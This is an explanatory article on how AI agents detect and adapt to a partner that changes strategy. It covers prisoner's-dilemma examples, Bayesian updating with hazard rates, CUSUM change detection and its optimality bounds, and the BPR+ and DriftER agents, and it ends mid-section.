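# How quickly AI agents revise their model of a partner who changes behaviour

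## Partners, models of partners, and kinds of deviation

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that predict what other agents will do. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, including people, robots, trading programs and chatbots with access to tools. Many researchers still say "opponent modelling", because much of the early work dealt with chess and other competitive games. Agent modelling is also needed outside competition, for example when a driverless car has to anticipate other drivers or a tutoring program has to work out what its pupil has misunderstood. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the idea back to the beginnings of game theory and to fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player counts the other's past moves and expects the same proportions in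 future.

Counting past moves works well as long as the other agent keeps behaving as before, but often it doesn't. A colleague stops sharing work, a rival tries a new tactic, a user who wanted a quick draft now wants a careful one, or a supervisor withdraws permission for something that was fine yesterday. The agent's predictions are then out of date, and the main question is how many more decisions it bases on them. A partner here is any agent, human or artificial, whose behaviour affects the outcome, including opponents and overseers (the people or systems that set, check or withdraw an agent's permissions).

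### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on changing partners uses one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. These are the usual payoffs, with the agent's first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

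In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so if both reason this way, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. In the iterated version, they play many rounds and see the result of each before the next. Defecting now can lead the other player to stop cooperating later, so it helps to know what rule that player is following.

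Four such rules, or strategies, come up often. A player using always cooperate or always defect ignores the other player's moves. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

A stationary partner follows one rule throughout the interaction, even if its moves vary. For example, a tit-for-tat player may cooperate in one round and defect in the next, but Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that the strategy is stationary, because it can be stated in terms of past moves without mentioning the round number. A switching partner replaces one rule with another during the interaction, at a moment called the change point.

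### What an agent believes about its partner

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some portion of the history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal, or the broad class of behaviour it belongs to. A partner model is whatever in an agent predicts the partner's next actions. Some programs store it as an explicit table of probabilities. In a neural network it may exist only implicitly, in the computation that turns past moves into the next one, so an outside observer has to infer it from the network's behaviour or ask the network for a forecast.

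One common design gives the agent a list of types, meaning strategies that it considers its partner might be following, with a probability for each. This is standard in ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with teammates whom the agent has never trained with. According to Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, the dominant way to revise the probabilities is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to follow in its odds form, which compares two types, A and B, after the partner makes a move:

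*new odds of A over B = old odds × (probability of the move under A ÷ probability of the move under B)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the agent cooperates in every round and considers only two partner types, tit-for-tat and always defect, and suppose either type makes the opposite of its intended move one time in ten. A cooperative move then has probability 0.9 under tit-for-tat and 0.1 under always defect, a ratio of 9. If the odds start even, three cooperative moves raise them to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, in favour of tit-for-tat. A defection in round four has a ratio of 1/9 and lowers the odds to 81 to 1, so the agent still reasonably expects cooperation.

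After twenty cooperative rounds the odds are about 12 billion billion to 1, and it takes twenty defections to make them even again. A type that starts with probability zero stays at zero, since zero times any ratio is zero. Mirsky and colleagues note that type-based methods usually assume that a teammate's type does not change. Under that assumption the slow revision is correct, because twenty cooperative rounds are overwhelming evidence about a partner who cannot switch. If the partner can switch, older rounds are weaker evidence about its current type. An agent can allow for this by assuming a hazard rate, a probability per round that the partner changes.

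### Further training and in-context adaptation

Agents also differ in what has to change inside them before their behaviour changes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its internal numbers (the weights, in a neural network) so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. An agent that keeps making these adjustments while it deals with its partner revises through further training. Q-learning, a standard method that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe, updates its estimate of an action's value after every reward by an amount that depends on a learning rate. When that rate is small, outdated estimates take many rounds to correct.

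An agent that adapts in context keeps its weights fixed and chooses actions based on the history of play, which it receives as part of its input. Language models, which learn to continue text, adapt this way when their prompt includes the record of a game. So do some agents trained by reinforcement learning. Mirsky and colleagues describe metalearning methods, in which the agent learns during training how to adapt, so no designer has to specify the method.

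An in-context agent could in principle reverse its behaviour after a single move by its partner, because its weights do not have to change first. Whether it does depends on how training shaped its response to such histories. The adaptation lasts only while the relevant history remains in the input.

### One defection after twenty rounds of cooperation

Suppose the agent and its partner have both cooperated for twenty rounds, as far as the agent can tell. In round 21 the partner defects. The defection has at least four possible explanations.

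The partner may have made a mistake. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat noise as random errors in carrying out a choice. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call such an error a mis-implementation and distinguish it from a misperception. In a mis-implementation, the partner meant to cooperate, but the recorded move, which determined both payoffs, was a defection. In a misperception, the partner did cooperate and the agent misread the move. An agent that can check its score can detect a misperception, because it will find 3 points where it expected 0. It can't detect a mis-implementation this way, because it really did score 0.

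The defection may instead be a reaction to something the agent did. Errors can also change the agent's own moves, and in Au and Nau's version of the game a player does not learn when this happens. If the agent chose to cooperate in round 20 but an error turned its move into a defection, a tit-for-tat partner following its usual rule defects in round 21. This looks unprovoked to the agent because it chose to cooperate in all twenty rounds.

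The partner may instead have followed one fixed strategy all along and only revealed it in round 21. Against a player who cooperates, grim trigger produces the same moves as tit-for-tat or always cooperate. After the agent's slip in round 20, a tit-for-tat partner would defect once, while a grim trigger partner would defect in every remaining round. A partner could also plan to defect in the last round without provocation. If it knows that round 21 is the last, it can take 5 instead of 3, and the agent has no later round in which to punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains how this logic extends backwards: if both players will defect in the last round whatever happens, nothing they do in the round before can affect that, so they should defect there too, and so on back to round one. People rarely defect that early. In long games of known length, they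 behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. A partner that plans a last-round defection never replaces its rule, so it counts as stationary, but it fails the narrower test of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues because its rule depends on the round number.

The remaining possibility is that the partner really has changed strategy, say from tit-for-tat to always defect. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish slow adaptation, in which a strategy moves only slightly from one round to the next, from abrupt adaptation, which has no limit on the size of the step. Whether a partner has changed depends partly on how a strategy is defined. Au and Nau define it as a function from the whole history of play to a probability of cooperating, so one could say that a partner who "switched" in round 21 had followed a single rule all along, which was to cooperate up to round 20 and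 defect afterwards. Such a rule can be written to fit any history after the fact, which makes it useless for prediction. The idea of a change is therefore useful only relative to a list of rules simple enough for the agent to learn. Au and Nau's program estimates how likely the partner is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They count a grim partner's move to defection, once triggered, among the sudden changes to which the program must adapt, although the partner is still following its original strategy.

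If the agent goes on cooperating after round 21, the explanations lead to the following, apart from further errors:

| Explanation | Partner's moves from round 22 | Evidence that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the partner | Cooperation | A log showing that the agent's round-20 move went through as cooperation |
| Tit-for-tat reacting to the agent's slip | Cooperation | A log showing that the agent's move came out as a defection |
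| Grim trigger, set off by the agent's slip | Defection for good | The same log, and no return to cooperation |
| Planned last-round defection | None, as the game is over | Whether the partner knew the length; another game with the same partner |
| Switch to always defect | Defection until any further switch | A clean log for round 20; a lasting return to cooperation would rule out grim trigger |

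One more round can give strong evidence of whether a defection was a mistake or a switch to always defect. If the agent assumes a 1 per cent chance of a slip in any round and a hazard rate of 1 per cent, the two explanations of a defection in round 21 are equally probable. The partner either kept its rule and slipped (0.99 × 0.01) or switched and carried out its new move correctly (0.01 × 0.99). Leaving aside the chance that the partner switched one round later, a second defection in round 22 makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of a switch, whereas cooperation makes them 99 to 1 in favour of a mistake.

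An agent cannot distinguish a triggered grim partner from one who has switched permanently to always defect by playing more rounds. Both defect in every remaining round, so each round has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds between them unchanged. The agent needs other evidence, such as a reliable record of its own moves.

Some changes in a partner's strategy do not change its moves. If a partner switches from always cooperate to grim trigger in round 10 while the agent is cooperating, it continues to cooperate as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent playing tit-for-tat cannot distinguish between any two strategies that never defect first. To tell them apart, it would have to defect on purpose. The encyclopedia describes a sequence of three opening moves that would identify a partner from a short list of familiar strategies, but the sequence begins with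 a defection, which ends any chance of cooperation with a partner playing grim trigger.

An agent usually loses fewer points by waiting to see whether the deviation continues. When a move breaks an established pattern, Au and Nau's program keeps its old model, counts further violations, and revises the model only if they persist. With the payoffs above, an agent that waits against a real defector loses one point a round, scoring 0 instead of 1. An agent that wrongly ends a good partnership loses two points a round, scoring 1 instead of 3, for as long as the mutual defection lasts. In Au and Nau's experience, cooperation is hard to re-establish once it has collapsed.

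### Three delays and the false alarm

Detection delay is the number of rounds from the change point until the agent judges that something has changed. Belief lag runs from the change point until the agent's predictions fit the new behaviour, and action lag until its own behaviour suits the changed partner. One agent can have very different values for them. Here the partner switches from tit-for-tat to always defect:

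| Round | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Partner begins to defect | Change point |
| 22 | Agent judges that something has changed | Detection delay: 1 round |
| 25 | Agent puts at least 90 per cent on defection | Belief lag: 4 rounds |
| 33 | Agent begins to defect | Action lag: 12 rounds |

The agent scored 0 instead of 1 in each of the twelve rounds from 21 to 32, which suggests it was slow to adjust, though it would seem quick to an observer who asked only whether it had noticed the change. The belief lag also depends on the 90 per cent threshold, and a stricter threshold would give a longer lag for the same agent.

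Gaps like these arise because noticing a change, predicting behaviour and choosing an action can be separate tasks. Mirsky and colleagues list modelling teammates, selecting actions and adapting to changes as distinct subtasks, and much of the research they survey deals with only some of them. An agent may detect that its old model is wrong before it can tell what should replace it; Au and Nau's program keeps using the old rules for a while in this situation. Predictions may also lag because of anchoring, which means giving early evidence too much weight in later judgements. Language models are also susceptible to it. An agent may also predict accurately but still choose a poor action.

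The delays need not occur in the order the table lists them. A tit-for-tat player facing the same switch defects in round 22, so its action lag is one round. It has no partner model, so detection delay and belief lag do not apply to it. If the partner had instead switched from tit-for-tat to grim trigger, a cooperating agent would have had no reason to change its behaviour, so its action lag would be zero even if its beliefs never became accurate.

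A false alarm is a judgement that the partner has changed when it has not. An agent that treats every unexpected move as a change has no detection delay, but it raises a false alarm at every slip. Waiting for two surprises in a row still leaves a high risk of false alarms in a long game. Au and Nau calculate that, with errors in a tenth of rounds, a game of 200 rounds has an 84 per cent chance of containing two consecutive errors. More tolerance lowers the risk, but the agent then loses more points when the partner really does change. Too little tolerance can lose just as many. Two tit-for-tat players, who answer every defection at once, fall into long runs of retaliation after a single error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their long-run average as that of two players choosing at random, which is 2.25 points a round with these payoffs, compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation.

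## How long revision has to take

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between late detection and false alarms since factories began to monitor production lines in the 1920s. For simple partners, they can calculate the minimum delay for a given rate of false alarms.

The example used throughout this section is a partner that ignores what the agent does. It cooperates in each round with probability 0.9 until it changes, and with probability 0.2 afterwards. Over the first 50 rounds it has cooperated 45 times, including the last several rounds. Then it starts to defect. The agent's shortest possible belief lag, with one half as the threshold, is the number of defections in a row it has to see before it thinks cooperation in the next round is less likely than not. The lag can't be shorter because a defection is the strongest evidence of this change that a single round can provide.

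### Four ways of weighing the same 50 rounds

Take first the Bayesian agent with fixed types. It considers two, one that cooperates with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.2, and starts with even odds. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, and each defection divides them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying large numbers. A cooperative move adds ln 4.5 = 1.504 to the log odds, and a defection subtracts ln 8 = 2.079. After 50 rounds the agent has

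*45 × 1.504 − 5 × 2.079 = 57.29*

which means odds of about 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1. Dividing 57.29 by 2.079 gives 27.5, so 27 defections leave the cooperative type ahead and the 28th puts it behind. The agent's forecast of cooperation then drops from 73 per cent to 40 per cent.

Fictitious play does without types and uses the proportion of past rounds in which the partner cooperated. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011), in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, write the update as

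*new estimate = (1 − 1/t) × old estimate + (1/t) × (1 if the partner cooperated, 0 if not)*

where *t* is the number of rounds so far. The step 1/*t* shrinks as the game goes on, and the first defection in round 51 moves the estimate only from 0.900 to 0.882. After *k* defections the estimate is 45 ÷ (50 + *k*). It equals exactly one half at *k* = 40 and falls below it at 41. As Smyrnakis and Leslie point out, giving every observation the same weight amounts to assuming that the partner draws its moves from a fixed distribution.

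They also describe geometric fictitious play, which replaces the shrinking step with a constant one. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the weight of every old observation shrinks by a tenth each round and the newest move gets a weight of 0.1. If the estimated probability of cooperation is 0.9 when the defections begin, each defection multiplies it by 0.9, so it falls to 0.531 after five defections and 0.478 after six. Such an agent effectively remembers about ten rounds, however many it has played.

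The last agent is Bayesian again, with the same two types, but it assumes a hazard rate *h* of 0.02, a 2 per cent chance in every round that the partner switches from one type to the other. Before each new move it therefore adjusts its odds:

*adjusted odds = (odds × (1 − h) + h) ÷ (odds × h + 1 − h)*

During a run of cooperation the adjusted odds settle at about 38 to 1. The first defection divides them by 8, which leaves 4.8 to 1. The adjustment for a possible switch lowers them to 4.4 to 1, and the second defection lowers them to 0.55 to 1. The forecast of cooperation is then 45 per cent, so two defections are enough to bring it below half.

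| Rule | Defections in a row, after 50 rounds | The same, after 500 rounds | Average rounds needed after 50, if the partner still cooperates one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, fixed types | 28 | 276 | about 43 |
| Plain average | 41 | 401 | about 68 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 6 | 6 | about 9 |
| Bayes, hazard rate 0.02 | 2 | 2 | about 3 |

The third column assumes that the partner cooperated in 450 of the 500 rounds. The time the agent takes to revise grows in proportion to the length of the partnership under the first two rules, but hardly depends on it under the other two.

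### Why a hazard rate puts a ceiling on certainty

If the agent assumes that its partner's type is fixed, the log odds can rise without limit. While the partner cooperates nine times in ten, they rise by an average of 0.9 × 1.504 − 0.1 × 2.079 = 1.15 a round. It then takes about 55 defections to cancel the rise from 100 such rounds.

A hazard rate changes this because an agent that was completely sure of its partner's type after round 50 would still have to allow a 2 per cent chance of a switch before round 51. Its odds before seeing the next move can therefore never exceed 0.98 to 0.02, or 49 to 1. In logarithms the ceiling is ln((1 − *h*) ÷ *h*), which is 3.89 here. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives this ceiling for choices between two alternatives. When the agent is very sure, its evidence stops accumulating at the ceiling.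 When it is unsure, it behaves like a leaky accumulator and keeps a fraction of roughly 1 − 2*h* of its previous log odds. The rule reduces to Bayes with fixed types at *h* = 0, where the leak and the ceiling both vanish, and to judging by the latest move alone at *h* = 0.5.

The ceiling rises slowly as *h* falls. An agent that expects a switch only once in 1,000 rounds has a ceiling of 999 to 1, and in the worked example it needs four defections instead of two. So assuming even a tiny hazard rate is very different from assuming none.

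People seem to adjust in a similar way. Glaze and colleagues showed volunteers a series of stars on a screen and asked which of two triangles each star came from. The probability that the source would switch, called the hazard rate, ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 between blocks of trials, and nobody told the volunteers what it was. They adapted to it, but imperfectly. The hazard rates that best explained their choices correlated with the true ones at 0.72, and for 43 of the 48 people a model whose hazard rate varied by block fitted better than one with a single rate. Assuming a hazard rate that is too high or too low can reduce accuracy. In a later experiment, *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, people behaved as if reversals had a probability of 0.115 per trial in one version of the task and 0.191 in another. Assuming 0.115 gave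 more accurate answers when reversals came about once in 12 trials, and assuming 0.191 did so when they came about once in six.

A fixed forgetting factor has the same weakness. Smyrnakis and Leslie object that the designer has to choose it in advance, which requires knowing how the partner will change. Their algorithm instead adjusts the factor after every round, in whichever direction would have made the partner's latest move more probable. The algorithm converged about as fast as older versions of fictitious play, or faster, in a small coordination game, a problem of assigning vehicles to targets and a simulated disaster response. Researchers have since fitted forgetting factors to language models.

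### What a false alarm costs

The quickest rule in the table also produces the most false alarms. A partner who still cooperates nine times in ten will sometimes defect twice in a row by chance, and the agent will then wrongly expect defection. On average, it takes ten rounds for a defection to occur and one more to see whether another follows. Another follows one time in ten, so two chance defections in a row take an average of ten 11-round attempts, or about 110 rounds.

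An agent that only makes forecasts soon corrects the error, because one cooperative move by the partner brings the agent's forecast of cooperation back to about 70 per cent. But if the agent responds by defecting, a partner who retaliates may not make that cooperative move.

Two tit-for-tat players show how bad this can get. Suppose each of them makes the opposite of its intended move in 1 per cent of rounds. After one slip, one player has defected and the other has cooperated. Each then copies the other, so they take turns to defect and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. This goes on until the next slip, which comes about 50 rounds later because either player can make it. Half the time that slip restores mutual cooperation. The other half of the time it leads to mutual defection, at 1 point a round, and the players need yet another slip to get back to taking turns. Write *L* for the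 points each player loses, on average, between the first slip and the return of mutual cooperation:

*L = 50 × 0.5 + ½ × (50 × 2 + L)*

The solution is *L* = 150. After a single slip, each player loses about 150 points over about 150 rounds. Cooperation then lasts about 50 rounds before the next slip, so the average loss is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75 points a round, which gives the long-run score of 2.25. Making slips rarer doesn't raise the average, because the periods of retaliation get longer in the same proportion.

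Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes answering a defection with cooperation. If players do this one time in three, a slip starts a run of alternating defections that lasts three rounds on average, including the slip. Each player loses about 1.5 points instead of 150, and the long-run score rises to about 2.97.

Forgiveness lowers the generous player's score when its partner really has changed. Against a partner who always defects, it scores 0 in a third of rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.67 instead of 1. Partners can also gain by exploiting it if it forgives too often. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gets 5 points in the first round. In the second, it gets 3 points if the player forgives and nothing otherwise. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned it 6 points, so defecting once is better on average when the chance of forgiveness exceeds one third.

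Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective among players who had not adapted to noise. Among players who had, a contrite version did even better. When it defects by mistake and the other player retaliates, it does not retaliate in turn. This strategy only works if a player knows that noise changed its move, and players in Au and Nau's version of the game do not know this.

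### The least delay for a given rate of false alarms

An agent can buy fewer false alarms by waiting for more evidence, and the price is lower than one might expect. The standard method is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give its modern form:

*new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + ln(probability of the move after the change ÷ probability before it))*

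The agent declares a change when the score, which starts at zero, reaches a threshold. In the worked example, a defection adds 2.08 and a cooperative move subtracts 1.50, but the score never goes below zero. Without that floor, 50 rounds of cooperation would make the score so negative that many defections would be needed to offset it before the agent could detect a change. The same accumulation slows down Bayes with fixed types.

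Three defections in a row raise the score from 0 to 6.24, enough to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 6.2. Two defections, a cooperative move and two more defections also trigger it. A partner who has not changed sets off a false alarm about once in 1,000 rounds. Starting from a score of zero, a partner whose cooperation rate has dropped to 0.2 triggers the alarm after about 4.4 rounds on average. Compared with the two-defection rule, this threshold reduces false alarms ninefold and delays detection by less than two rounds.

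Could some cleverer procedure do much better? The answer is in a theorem from Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. Lorden considered every procedure whose average time to a false alarm is at least some number γ, and measured each by its worst expected delay, over all possible change points and all possible histories before the change. As γ grows, the smallest delay that any procedure can achieve approaches

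*ln γ ÷ D*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. This is the average amount by which one round of the new behaviour raises the log odds that a change has happened. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches the limit. Fifteen years later Moustakides proved that, on Lorden's measure, it is exactly optimal for every γ, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount.

For a fall from 0.9 to 0.2, the divergence is

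*D = 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36*

With one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, ln γ is 6.91 and the delay is 6.91 ÷ 1.36, or about 5 rounds. The direct count above gave 4.4, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. (Both figures include the round in which the change happens, so the detection delay as defined earlier is one round shorter.)

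For a fall from 0.9 to 0.7, the calculation is

*D = 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154*

and the delay is about 45 rounds. The partner now defects three times as often as before, yet even the best detector needs that long to be sure, because most of what it sees still looks like the old behaviour.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 ÷ *D* rounds, which is 1.7 for the large fall and 15 for the small one. A long delay is therefore hard to justify as caution when a partner changes drastically, but a delay of dozens of rounds may be the best any agent could do when the change is slight.

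Lorden's result assumes that moves are independent of one another, but real partners react to earlier moves. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the statistician T. L. Lai extended the theory in 1998 by having the detector use the probability of each move given everything that came before. Under certain regularity conditions, CUSUM remains optimal in the limit, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of Lai's work, also notes.

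With a reactive partner, the speed of detection depends on the agent's own moves. Suppose a partner who slips in a tenth of rounds switches from tit-for-tat to always defect. While the agent cooperates, the chance of a cooperative reply falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at the switch, so the divergence is 1.76 and the delay is about 4 rounds. While the agent defects, both strategies reply with a defection nine times in ten, so the divergence is zero and the agent cannot detect the switch, however long it watches.

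### Tracking how long the current behaviour has lasted

CUSUM produces an alarm, but an agent also needs a forecast, and it may not know how the partner will behave after changing. Bayesian online change-point detection provides a forecast without needing the new behaviour to be specified in advance. Adams and MacKay (2007) describe the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, credit Fearnhead and Liu with deriving it independently in 2007.

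The central quantity is the run length, the number of rounds since the partner last changed. The agent keeps a probability for every possible run length, and for each one a separate tally of the partner's moves within that run. After each new move it does the following:

1. For each run length, it works out how probable the move was, using only the tally for that run.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by that figure, so run lengths that predicted the move badly lose weight.
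3. It splits each result in two. A share of 1 − *h* goes to the run continuing, which makes it one round longer. A share of *h* goes to the run having ended, and all these shares together form the probability of run length zero.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1 and adds the move to the tallies of the continuing runs. A new run starts with an empty tally.
5. It forecasts the next move by averaging the forecasts of all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

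We can apply this to the worked example, with *h* = 0.02 and an agent that does not know the partner's cooperation rates of 0.9 and 0.2. At the start of a run, the agent treats every cooperation rate as equally likely. It therefore forecasts cooperation with probability 0.5 when its tally is empty, and with probability 46 ÷ 52, or 0.88, after 45 cooperative moves in 50. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the agent is sure at round 50 that the partner has not yet changed.

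| Defections in a row | Probability that the old run still holds | Forecast of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
| 1 | 92% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 27% | 38% |

The first defection has a probability of 6 ÷ 52 under the old run and one half under a new run, a ratio of a little over 4 in favour of a change. For an agent that knows the new behaviour, the ratio is 8. Without that knowledge, the forecast takes three defections to drop below one half, one more than for the agent that knew both rates.

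The method discards old evidence only to the extent that new evidence suggests the partner has changed. If the partner goes back to cooperating after one defection, the long run keeps most of its probability and its tally of 51 moves. A forgetting factor would have discarded most of those moves whether or not the partner had changed. The method needs more memory as the game goes on, because the number of run lengths grows by one each round. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping those whose combined probability is below a cutoff such as 1 in 10,000. They tested the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the run length fell to zero at abrupt shifts in rock, and the forecasts became less certain just afterwards, when the new run had little data.

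### When the agent knows neither the old behaviour nor the new

The delays of 5 and 45 rounds assume that the agent knows the probabilities of the partner's actions both before and after the change. Xie and colleagues list this as a requirement of CUSUM, but agents rarely know both for real partners. An agent can estimate the earlier probabilities fairly well from the partner's behaviour so far, but it can't tell in advance how the partner will act in a betrayal or after a change of plan.

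Not knowing the new behaviour is the smaller problem. A generalised likelihood-ratio test compares every possible change point and new rate, and uses the combination that fits best. Lorden showed in the same 1971 paper that, for a broad family of distributions, the test reaches the same limit, ln γ ÷ *D*, whatever the new rate is. The extra delay grows more slowly than the total delay, so its share of the total shrinks to zero in the limit, but it is noticeable in short games.

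*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) gives a test that assumes neither the rate before the change nor the rate after it. The test compares a single unknown rate for the whole history with one unknown rate up to a certain round and another afterwards. If the agent tests for a change right after round 50, the evidence passes 1,000 to 1 on the fifth consecutive defection. An agent that knew both rates would get there on the fourth, since 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 is 4,096. Not knowing when the change happened causes a longer delay than not knowing the rates, because the test divides its weight among candidate dates. The date nearest round 50 gets a weight of only 1/182, so the evidence for that date has to be 182 times stronger.

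Whether an agent should wait for such evidence before adapting depends on its environment. Gulati and colleagues studied bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. Their agent could use its short-term memory only after the test detected a change. In one large set of changing environments, it lost 27.7 per cent less reward than an otherwise identical agent that could adapt at once. In a second set, taken from earlier research, it lost 8.2 per cent more.

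Ignorance of the old behaviour is harder to overcome, because the agent has nothing to compare the new moves with. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use detectors that need neither rate in advance, but their guarantees hold only if the agent has enough observations from before the change and the change is large enough. More observations are needed, both before and after the change, when the noise is greater or the shift is smaller, and halving the shift quadruples the number. The agent may therefore fail to notice that a partner changed in the first few rounds. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, instead fixes the acceptable delay for a given new behaviour and then makes false alarms as rare as possible.

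All these methods treat the partner's moves as random, but a partner with its own plans may not behave that way. *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) analyses a detector that observes only the decisions of agents who anticipate their own later choices and learn from each other's decisions. In this setting, the usual rule of declaring a change once its probability passes a threshold is no longer optimal. The best policy can be to declare a change at one probability but not at a higher one.

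A partner who knows the agent's detector can also stay just below its threshold. If the CUSUM has a threshold of 6.2, the partner could repeat a cycle of two defections and three cooperative moves. The score would climb to 4.16 and return to zero in each cycle, never setting off the alarm, although the partner now defects in 40 per cent of rounds instead of 10. The agent can guard against this by running a second CUSUM that looks for a fall in the cooperation rate to 0.7. In this second test, a defection adds 1.10 and a cooperative move subtracts 0.25, so the score rises by 1.44 every five rounds. With a threshold of ln 1,000, the second CUSUM would detect the change in the 22nd round.

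## Agents that test whether the partner has changed

When an agent detects that its partner has changed, it can adapt much more quickly if it has met the new behaviour before and stored a response to it. Researchers built a series of agents on this idea between 2015 and 2024. Most monitor either their own score or the accuracy of their predictions, and this choice affects which changes they miss.

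### A drop in score as the sign of a switch

Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy proposed Bayesian policy reuse in 2015, originally for a single agent facing an unfamiliar task. The agent has a library of policies (rules for choosing actions) and, for each policy, a performance model that gives the probability of each possible score on each known task. After each attempt, the agent shifts its belief towards the tasks on which the score it earned was likely.

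Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, adapted the method to partners who switch, and called the result BPR+. The tasks become partner types, and the library holds the best response to each. BPR+ repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a response, favouring those with a good chance of beating the score it currently expects.
2. It plays the response and notes the score.
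3. It updates its belief about the partner's type by Bayes' rule, then adds a small amount where needed so that no type's probability reaches zero.
4. It checks whether any known type explains its recent scores. If none does, it starts to learn a new one.

Suppose the agent has been earning 3 points a round by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, and the partner switches to always defect. The agent's score drops to 0, which is very unlikely against tit-for-tat and typical of always defect. The small addition in step 3 limits the agent's certainty, much as a hazard rate does. If it keeps the probability of always defect at 1 per cent, and a score of 0 is nine times as likely under always defect as under tit-for-tat, the odds in favour of tit-for-tat fall from 99:1 to about 1:7 after three scores of 0.

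BPR+ took about three rounds to notice this switch in a 100-round game where the partner changed halfway. An earlier agent, which explored at random until one of its stored models matched perfectly, took more than 30. The partners in these games never make mistakes, so a single defection against an agent that has just cooperated rules out tit-for-tat, and a perfect observer would need only one round. The experiment therefore could not show how often mistakes would cause false alarms, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give no rate.

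To recognise an unknown type of partner, BPR+ calculates how probable each recent score was under each known type. If the average probability over seven rounds is below 0.8 for every known type, it starts exploring, for example by making random moves, and counts how the partner replies after each combination of previous moves. It calculates a best response from these counts. It then simulates its old responses against the new type, and the new response against the old types, to complete its performance models.

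In one test, BPR+ started with tit-for-tat and Pavlov in its library. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The partner switched strategy every 100 rounds. When it first used always defect, in round 100, BPR+ took about 60 rounds to find a good response. When the partner returned to always defect in round 300, BPR+ took about three. The library therefore shortened the action lag, but only for a strategy the agent had already met.

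### Wrong predictions as the sign of a switch

*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, which starts without a library. DriftER spends a fixed number of rounds learning the partner's behaviour, then predicts what will happen in each round. It estimates its error rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval. In a long record, a wrong prediction raises the upper end of the interval and a correct one lowers it. After *n* rises in a row, DriftER flags a switch and learns a new model from scratch.

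In practice, DriftER waits for *n* wrong predictions in a row. If a stationary partner departs from the model in at most a share ε of rounds, the chance that *n* given rounds all go wrong is at most εⁿ. This bound equals δ when *n* = log δ ÷ log ε. According to its underlying theorem, DriftER detects a change with probability 1 − δ if *n* is of that order. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives *n* = 3.

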